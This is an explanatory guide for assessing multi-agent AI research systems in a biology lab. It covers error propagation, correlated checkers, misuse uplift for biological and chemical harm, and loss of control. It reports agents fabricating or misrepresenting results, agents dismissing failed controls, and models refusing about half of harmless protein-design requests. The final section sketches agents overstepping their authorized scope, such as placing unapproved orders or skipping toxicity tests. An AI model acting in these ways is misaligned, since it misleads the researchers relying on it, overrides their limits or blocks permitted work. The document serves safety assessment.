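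The calculation assumes that a month's delay in forming a hypothesis delays the treatment by a month, which is often untrue. If the only hospital able to run the trial has no places until the autumn, a hypothesis that arrives in June instead of May delays nobody's treatment. If it takes ten years to get from an idea to a treatment, Robin's estimated saving of five months of thought would shorten that time by about 4%, and only if the laboratory was ready to start at once. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate answer almost instantly and at almost no cost. Generating huge numbers of candidates has worked well in mathematics. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so a thousand extra hypotheses may only lengthen the queue for testing.

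Defenders of the agents reasonably argue that better hypotheses help even when trials are the bottleneck. If ten out of a hundred drugs succeed and better selection raises this to twelve, patients get 20% more treatments from the same number of trials. This is probably the largest benefit that research agents could bring, but it also has the least evidence. No drug from Co-Scientist or Robin has reached a trial, and the liver comparison is far too small to show that the system picks better targets than a scientist.

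Speed matters more where thinking takes up a large share of the total time. During an outbreak, a virus can change within months, so a faster way to redesign nanobodies might determine whether they are useful. In the lung team's more ordinary case, the candidates would need animal tests and years of trials, so a three-week assessment before the robot starts would probably affect patients very little. A three-week delay between the last trial and the pharmacy would affect them far more, so the team's estimate should include where in the process each delay falls.

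## Assessing errors that agents pass on to each other and to the literature

Every benefit in the lung team's estimate depends on the team's results being correct. A single program can also make errors, but a team has more places for an error to start and more agents to build on it.

### Errors that travel down a chain

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that control all of their own agents, gives the example of a factory where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The last three agents do their jobs properly, but with the wrong number. In the lung team, a literature agent might record a dose given in micrograms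 as milligrams, and every later agent would work with a dose a thousand times too high.

A message can also mislead without containing anything false. In another of their examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the problem is fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. The word "active" could cause a similar error in a laboratory if one agent uses it for a drug that binds to its target and another uses it for a drug that reduces scarring.

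Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured how quickly facts disappear when a language model repeatedly rewrites a text. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, a change that would be easy to overlook in a single step.

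Both models are long out of date, and a humorous rewrite encourages changes that a protocol summary does not, so assessors should not apply the 6% to a current system. But a later agent still needs access to the source to recover a fact that an earlier message left out. Assessors should therefore check whether agents pass on the original paper or measurement along with their summary of it.

Small failure rates in actions add up in the same way. Suppose a workflow has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the result. The workflow then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). For it to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 100.

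If each step had been 99% reliable, AutoDNA's storage run of 9,365 steps would almost certainly have failed. Either the steps must have been far more reliable, or the system must have repaired errors along the way. The difference matters because a system can repair only the errors it detects.

### Agents that agree too readily

Discussion between agents can spread the errors it is meant to catch. Language models tend to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's confident mistake can persuade a second agent, whose agreement then makes the claim more convincing to a third. All the agents can end up agreeing on a claim that none of them had much reason to believe.

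Agents also tend to compromise with less expert teammates. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models fell short of their expert member's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. Larger teams did worse. Compromising also made the teams harder to sabotage, so training agents not to do it may make teams more vulnerable.

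*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a simple model to show when discussion makes agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Discussion then lowers the team's average accuracy if it starts above a / (a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 80% fall to 76% after one round and approach 67% with further rounds, while agents that start at 50% improve.

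The model leaves out how many colleagues disagree with an agent, which surely matters. Still, an assessor can estimate a and b quite easily by giving the team questions with known answers and counting in the logs how often agents change their answers in each direction.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

Many systems use some agents to check the work of others, as Co-Scientist does with its reviewing and ranking agents. An extra checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the others.

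Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same one only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that for half of all errors, the three either all catch the error or all miss it, perhaps because they share a model that learned the same misconception. They miss 20% of that half, which is 10% of all errors. They are still independent on the other half and miss 0.8% of it, which adds 0.4%. The team therefore misses 10.4% of errors, 13 times as many as if all misses were independent, and adding more checkers of the same kind could not bring this below 10%.

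Measurements suggest that agents' errors can overlap heavily. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes of agents on 50 forecasting questions. Agents that used the same model had errors with a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A group of n such agents is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters, so ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one agent alone, which got 70.2%.

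Using checkers from different companies helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Exam questions avoid that difficulty because their answers are fixed. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A user may not know in advance which model is best, and models may share fewer misconceptions about lung biology than about Colombian law. But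 an assessor shouldn't treat a second company's model as an independent check without testing it. Fixed rules, such as a short script that compares the date on the plate map with the robot's log, are still the safer check.

### Work that no agent checks

Some errors get through because every agent assumes that another has dealt with them. Reid and colleagues describe a shop where one agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge number, assuming that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Each decision makes sense by itself, but the shop ends up with a warehouse full of consoles that it can't sell.

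In the lung team, the critic checks whether papers support a hypothesis, and the analysis agent checks the statistics. The coding agent calculates doses from the concentrations in the stock database, and the instrument agent carries out the resulting layout. If a technician dilutes a stock bottle without recording it, no agent is responsible for detecting the change.

A good way to look for such gaps is to annotate the diagram of message routes in the system description. Beside each arrow, the assessor writes what the message claims, which agent or person would notice if it were false, and what they would compare it with. Naming the critic agent is a poor answer if that agent reads only a summary.

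### Whether a team beats a single agent

The benefits of using a team have to outweigh these additional failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison cited here, tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The table gives average success rates, with the relative change from a single agent in brackets.

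| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | 27.8% (−19%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | 44.4% (−15%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | 17.0% (−70%) |

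Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time and then combine what they found. The Minecraft tasks required a short sequence of actions, each depending on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing.

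Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though the office tasks were a partial exception. A related finding, that a team's results depend on how well a single agent does, was the only one that clearly held up when the researchers accounted for having just six sets of tasks.

In this study, agents that worked separately and only pooled their answers "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The comparison still favours a coordinator that checks results before combining them, but an assessor shouldn't write that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes.

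Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation for why dividing work among agents often fails to help. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Because M comes entirely from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does (I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)). On questions that required linking several facts, a single agent matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens, except when the limit was too low for useful reasoning.

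This argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it has read. If C is 400 papers, the agent may overlook the one that matters, and several agents that each read 40 could do better. The argument also doesn't apply if the agents start with different information.

Many reported gains for teams of agents come from an unfair comparison. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, so comparing them with one agent making one call doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of more attempts. In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate attempts 74.7%.

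His audit of nine studies includes 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, and 53 of those advantages disappeared when the team was compared with repeated attempts. The audit seems to include the two studies above, so it isn't independent confirmation of them. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result. With the same number of model calls, its team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied.

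None of these comparisons involved a laboratory, but they suggest that the lung team could gain from several agents searching the literature in parallel and should probably let one agent write the robot's protocol. Developers can have other reasons to separate agents, such as keeping the one that reads web pages away from the robot, but those need their own justification. If a developer claims that a team is more accurate, the assessor should ask how a single agent performed with the same budget.

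### Silent failures at the bench

Equipment can introduce errors that leave every message looking normal. Suppose one channel of the lung team's pipette clogs, so that a row of wells gets no drug. The robot reports success, the plate reader measures the scarring expected in untreated cells, and the analysis agent correctly reports no effect, so the planner drops those drugs.

An error that makes a team discard a useful drug is harder to find than one that makes a useless drug look promising. The team will probably discover the second kind when it retests the drug, but nobody retests the drugs on the discard list, so a good one could stay there for years.

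Gradual drift can be just as misleading. If the plate reader's lamp dims during the week and a lower reading means less scarring, drugs tested on Friday will seem better than those tested on Monday. The planner chooses each round of drugs based on the results of the previous one, so the drift would look like steady progress.

PNNL's AutoLabs checks its own work when it turns a scientist's goal into robot instructions, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert involved. Checking the instructions also wouldn't detect a clogged pipette. Each plate therefore needs untreated wells and wells with a drug of known effect, in positions that change from plate to plate, and a dye can show whether liquid reached the wells. The assessor should make sure that the automated loop stops when one of these controls gives the wrong reading, since an agent might otherwise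 find a reason to dismiss it.

### From the laboratory into print

A-Lab shows how an error in a self-driving laboratory's results can reach a leading journal. It used robots to make inorganic powders and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, claimed in its abstract that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics then questioned whether the X-ray diffraction patterns identified the compounds correctly and whether the compounds were new.

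*Author Correction* reports that the researchers re-analysed the patterns by hand. They removed one compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive, which lowers the success rate from 71% to a little over 60%. The researchers did the re-analysis themselves, although outside reviewers assessed it.

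The platform's analysis of its own data therefore mostly withstood scrutiny, but the claim of novelty was weaker. The researchers explain that they used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the corrected title uses "inorganic materials" instead. As with "stable" in the power-grid example, readers understood a narrow technical term differently. An assessor should compare the claims in a draft paper with what the software actually tested, including the definitions of words such as "new", "active" and "validated".

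*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a good paper. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model credits for each run, and computing power. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could delegate work to other agents. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

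The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers found five cases in the logs where a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent had explicit instructions to double-check this work and caught all five, so none reached the final drafts. This is encouraging evidence for having a coordinator check other agents' work, though the log review could have missed other cases.

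Most of the serious faults were in judgement. One agent tried a few ways to use a model's internal signals to detect a change in data, failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. An original author called this "a huge leap". The agents' own reviewer accepted no draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same approach.

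A critic agent that correctly identifies a fault offers little protection if the team is allowed to ignore it. The assessor should find out what happens after a rejection, and whether anything other than a person can make the planner start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. The core research team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Neither project involved a physical experiment. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, but newer models might do better.

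### Peer review and the choice of questions

If agents can easily produce weak papers, reviewers, who were already struggling, will have to stop them. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where separate committees judged the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. They expect the growing number of AI-generated submissions to make this problem worse, but they don't measure by how much, and biomedical journals may differ.

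Unreliable review also makes acceptance weak evidence of a system's quality. Suppose a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can then announce it without mentioning the rest. When a developer cites a published paper as proof, the assessor should ask how many papers the system wrote and how many the developer submitted.

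Agents may also narrow the questions that researchers ask. Both agents in the Kirgis experiment began with their most ambitious ideas and gave them up within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Two projects can't show that science as a whole is narrowing. That would require comparing the topics studied by many groups that use agents with those studied by similar groups that don't. But the shared errors described earlier are some reason for concern, because laboratories that rely on the same few models may get the same suggestions and abandon the same ideas. The lung team can at least have a scientist read the list of abandoned hypotheses every month and revive any that the agents dropped on weak evidence.

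### Tests an assessor can run

**Planted errors.** The assessor puts known mistakes into a copy of the system and records which agent, if any, catches each one. For the lung team, these could be a retracted paper among the search results, a stock concentration that is ten times too high, an old plate map, and a row of wells left without drug. The errors should enter at different points in the chain, and any test at the bench should use harmless liquids. Afterwards, somebody has to delete the false entries from the shared memory.

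If the team catches all 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To look for shared blind spots, the assessor can give the same 50 errors to three checkers separately. If each checker misses ten and their misses are independent, the expected number of errors missed by all three is 0.4. If all three miss the same five errors, they share a weakness, which the assessor can probably identify from those errors.

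In a blind replication, someone outside the project repeats a sample of the experiments with coded tubes, without knowing which drugs the agents favoured. The sample should include discarded drugs, because a clogged pipette or a diluted bottle would otherwise go unnoticed. A second person should re-analyse the raw data with different software, much as the A-Lab researchers re-examined their diffraction patterns. If money is short, it is better to repeat ten results chosen at random than the ten most exciting ones, which the team would probably retest anyway.

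**Removal of one agent.** The assessor runs the same tasks with and without each agent, keeping the total budget the same, and also tries a single agent with repeated attempts. An agent whose removal improves the results should be removed. A laboratory can realistically detect only large effects, because reliably distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 70% one takes about 1,250 tasks per version if the versions work on different tasks, and somewhat fewer if they share them.

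An agent that guards against rare dangers, such as one that checks for toxic mixtures, may make no difference to ordinary tasks, so the assessor should judge it by removing it during the planted-error test. If the team catches just as many toxic mixtures without it, the assessment shouldn't list that agent as a safeguard.

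## Assessing misuse for biological and chemical harm

An agent that detects toxic mixtures protects against accidents, but it may do nothing to stop a user who wants to make one. Someone might also try to make a dangerous pathogen with a laboratory's agents and robots. People could attempt either kind of misuse before research agents existed, so the assessor has to estimate how much danger the system adds.

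### The added risk

The quantity to estimate is

added risk = number of people who would try × (chance of success with the system − chance without it) × harm from a success

"Without it" means with everything else those people could use, including textbooks, search engines and public chatbots. If the lung team's agents run on a model that anyone can rent, their answers to toxicology questions add almost nothing, but connecting that model to a robot may add a great deal.

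The term in brackets is a form of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. Studies usually report uplift as a ratio, but the formula needs a difference, and the two measures can rank the same users in opposite orders. In this invented example, each success would kill 1,000 people.

| Users | Would try | Chance without | Chance with | Ratio | Added deaths expected |
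|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 2 | 10 |
| Trained scientists | 20 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 100 |
| A state programme | 1 | 60% | 63% | 1.05 | 30 |

The novices have the largest ratio and the smallest added risk, which a single estimate for "users" would hide.

AI assistance probably helps some actors more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) predicts that lone actors will gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but that their lack of expertise will still hold them back at the bench. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. States already have specialists and equipment, so their relative gain is small, but even a modest improvement could matter a lot. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop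 everyone else. They are probably the most important case for a university laboratory, since a colleague with a valid account and years of training needs very little extra help.

Automation mainly raises the chance of success. A robot can do the pipetting for someone who never learned how, and it lets a trained person try more often. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can recognise a success.

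Agents can affect the other terms too, since an easier method may attract more people and a better design may do more harm. In that case, the assessor should calculate the whole risk with the system and subtract the whole risk without it. If the system in the example doubled both the number of novices and their chance of success, it would add 30 deaths in that row instead of 10.

### Novices at the bench

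*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

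Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

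This trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rate was much lower, leaving only nine successes to compare. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An assessor also shouldn't multiply 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project. In the same analysis, AI made completing the core sequence an estimated 1.32 times as likely, less than the estimate for a single typical task.

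The participants' chat logs help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for a harder task they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The participants had some advantages over an attacker, because they had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. But they had only four hours a day for eight weeks, while an attacker could persist for years with newer models and automated equipment. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, scheduled the results of a follow-up for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

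### Tests on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times "more accurate", but that is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts without it.

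The advantage disappeared in one test where both groups received the published paper describing the method they needed. Novices without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read for the answer rather than search for it. If so, some of the uplift in other tests came from help finding information that a patient person might eventually find without AI. But the test had other flaws, including a missing section in the participants' instructions, so its result doesn't establish this explanation.

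About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. A laboratory would be unwise to treat a model's refusals as its main protection.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working by themselves. They designed DNA fragments, wrote programs for a pipetting robot, and attempted a task related to the screening of DNA orders. Every model beat the median biologist on all three tasks, although the biologists had doctorates or equivalent experience. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 20%, while two models got full marks in all ten runs. This gap partly reflects the biologists' coding skills, since some of their errors were in programming.

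The researchers then ran one model's programs on a real robot, using DNA from a commercial kit. All three attempts joined the DNA correctly. A person helped by telling the model where the liquids were and passing on error messages, which the model used to correct its programs. With only three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 37% (95% confidence limit).

*Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a study by the American research institute RAND, examined a similar step from a digital design to physical DNA. It tested agents running on eight models with a simulated DNA synthesizer. The agents had to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for part of an influenza virus. According to a summary of the study, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the older models consistently overlooked a requirement for assembling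 the DNA, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably passed every criterion, including expert review.

The physical test used only the fluorescent protein. An agent running on o3, one of the older models, designed the DNA, and bacteria carrying it glowed green. The agent's laboratory protocol needed only minor changes. This single success shows that such a design can work, but it doesn't establish how often one would.

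Four of the models refused every request involving influenza, and two of these also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. A laboratory using either of those two for ordinary work could therefore have about half its requests refused. The RAND researchers made no serious attempt to bypass the refusals, so they warn against treating them as effective protection.

### Why the results differ

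The trial by Hong and colleagues seems reassuring and the computer tests seem alarming largely because they measure different parts of a project. Suppose a project needs a correct design and then successful bench work. A person with a 20% chance of getting the design right and a 5% chance of succeeding at the bench has a 1% chance overall. An agent that always gets the design right raises that to 5%, the most that better design alone can achieve.

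Participants in Hong's study had to do the bench work themselves, while those in Zhang's had to answer questions and solve problems. The agents in the other two studies did single steps that researchers had set up. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study.

None of these studies estimates how many people would try to cause harm. Hindustan Times reports that no public experiment has shown whether AI helps people make a real pathogen, or assessed whether it could help them sustain production long enough to make a weapon. Direct evidence may never exist, because making components of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

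The studies also don't compare people who have a team of agents connected to a robot with people who don't, which is the comparison the lung team's assessor most needs. The nearest evidence comes from CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system for gene editing. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers used it to carry out successful experiments, so people with some training can already put agents' plans into practice. They also point out that the software around a model can enable help that the model alone would restrict, so an assessor can't assume that the full system will refuse a request that the model alone refused.

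Evidence on chemical harm is more limited. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Those molecules would still have to be synthesized. Other AI systems, including Coscientist, have carried out ordinary chemical reactions on robotic equipment, but none of the studies above measured how much such systems would help someone make a chemical weapon.

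Chemical misuse needs its own estimate because the terms in the formula differ. A toxic chemical can't spread from person to person as some pathogens can, so a successful attack will usually harm fewer people, though it may be easier to carry out. The lung team's critic rejects drugs that would kill cells, so its records contain a list of toxic compounds. These drugs are all on the market and their dangers are largely public, so the list adds little risk. A team that designs new molecules should consider more carefully who can read its records of rejected compounds.

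### Whether remote laboratories replace hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement about these risks is about tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells under a microscope.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* challenges the importance of tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and it documents dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues instead that threat assessments give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down and too little to tacit knowledge and the difficulty of making many stages work together.

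One bomb-maker's success doesn't show how many others failed. Even accurate guidance may not be enough, since nearly all the participants with AI in Hong's trial failed to complete the core tasks. But the trial lasted eight weeks, which is a short time to learn laboratory work, so it is better evidence that lack of skill slows novices down than that it stops them.

Remote laboratories complicate the argument because the user may not need the skill. Turner (2026) observes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that AutoDNA still depends on human expertise, but the person who requests an experiment doesn't have to supply it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that people in the GPT-5 protein project only had to prepare, load and unload materials. Chan and colleagues describe another robotic system, BioMARS, that grows cells about as well as people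 do. Nearly half of Hong's internet group failed to grow cells.

These demonstrations are still far from a laboratory that lets a novice do anything an expert can. Turner notes that AutoDNA's experiments involved no manipulation of cells or animals, that some equipment failures needed human help, and that people interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA's developers also didn't measure how much it would help a novice.

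With a remote robotic laboratory, a user no longer has to know how to do an experiment, but the robot's owner can refuse to run it. If the owner knows its customers and reviews their projects, a novice may gain almost no ability to cause harm. The same equipment could add far more risk if the owner accepts any order that the robot can carry out.

The automatic checks in these laboratories were mostly built to catch experiments that would fail, so a dangerous experiment that would work could pass them. AutoDNA simulates the instrument code before running it, and software in the GPT-5 project checked that each design was scientifically sound and physically possible. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, says that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan with explicit human authorization and a way to pause experiments. Because a harmful project can be divided into steps that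 look harmless on their own, somebody has to review the whole project as well as each request.

### What developers' thresholds mean

Large AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Many also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. In 2025, developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, which is a much weaker claim than that the models would help. Zhang and colleagues note that novice trials contributed to Anthropic's stricter classification of Claude Opus 4, but also that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

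Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's later tests of its model Mythos, PhD-level experts using Mythos or Opus worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, argues that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. These results suggest that experts can have this problem too, although a better model could make fewer errors even if its users were no more skilled.

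An assessor reading a system card should record the exact model version, whether each threshold concerns novices or experts, whether the testers turned off the safeguards, and which tools they gave the model. Chan and colleagues point out that developers and policymakers haven't agreed on clear boundaries for the most dangerous capabilities, so "below the threshold" may mean different things at different companies.

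A model that falls below a threshold in the developer's tests can also become more capable when a laboratory connects it to other software. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that agents could manage initial interactions with specialist biological tools, which might let people with less expertise use those tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also warns that agents may coordinate several such tools with laboratory automation.

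The system card should also be current, because four frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared during the six months it took Active Site to publish its trial.

### Writing the finding

A useful finding specifies the users, the capability, the evidence and the uncertainty. "The biosecurity risk is low" specifies none of these, so nobody can check it. If the lung team has a robot stocked with approved drugs but no purchasing tool, the team's findings might look like this.

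| Users | What the system adds | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers without an account | Nothing beyond the public model | The access list and a test of the login | Small, unless someone steals an account |
| Students with an account | They can fill a plate without learning to pipette | Supervised runs with harmless dyes | Small for the drugs in the robot, large for anything added later |
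| Trained colleagues with an account | They can try more mixtures, including at night | The robot's speed compared with manual work | Large, because nobody has tested it |
| States | Almost nothing | They have their own robots and specialists | Small |

The capability column should be as specific as the assessor can make it without giving instructions. Chan and colleagues recommend separately measuring information acquisition, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A robot that helps a student with physical execution may not help them work out why an experiment failed.

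A single number for the added risk will usually be misleading. If the estimate of how many people would try could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the estimate of the change in their chance of success by a factor of 10, multiplying them could give a result that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. It is more honest to give a wide range or to state the conditions under which the finding holds. The lung team could write, "The system gives no practical help with making a pathogen as long as the robot holds only approved drugs and nobody can order biological materials through the system." The biosafety officer can check both conditions in an afternoon, and anyone who connects a purchasing tool will know that the finding no longer applies.

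The laboratory can also run its own uplift test by giving people with different levels of training a harmless task, with and without the system. It shouldn't expect precise results. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. With ten volunteers, the laboratory might discover that the robot makes a difficult task easy, but it could conclude very little from finding no difference.

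## Assessing loss of control

An agent can cause harm that nobody wanted by going beyond its authorized scope to finish an ordinary task. OpenAI treats this as a risk of its most capable models that is separate from misuse and exists "even in the absence of a malicious user".

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that call such events "control incidents." Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. An agent that puts a drug in the wrong well because it read an old plate map has made an error, which is not a control incident.

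An agent may well commit a breach using access it was given. If the lung team asks an agent only to compare suppliers' prices but gives it an account that can also place orders, placing an order would be a breach.

### Three degrees

The seriousness of a breach depends largely on how long people take to notice it, how long they then take to stop the agent, and how long after the breach begins the damage becomes permanent. A breach is caught if people notice it and stop the agent before the damage is permanent, unnoticed if the damage becomes permanent before anyone notices, and too late to stop if someone notices before then but can't stop the agent in time. The times in this table for the lung team are invented, except for two in the last row.

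| What the agent does | Noticed after | Stopping then takes | Damage is permanent after | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders an unapproved solvent from an outside supplier | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 day, when the solvent ships | Caught |
| Skips a drug's toxicity test and sends the drug to a partner | 3 months | 1 day | 2 weeks, when the partner gives it to mice | Unnoticed |
| Starts an unapproved experiment on the last of a donor's cells | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 1 hour, when the cells run out | Too late to stop |

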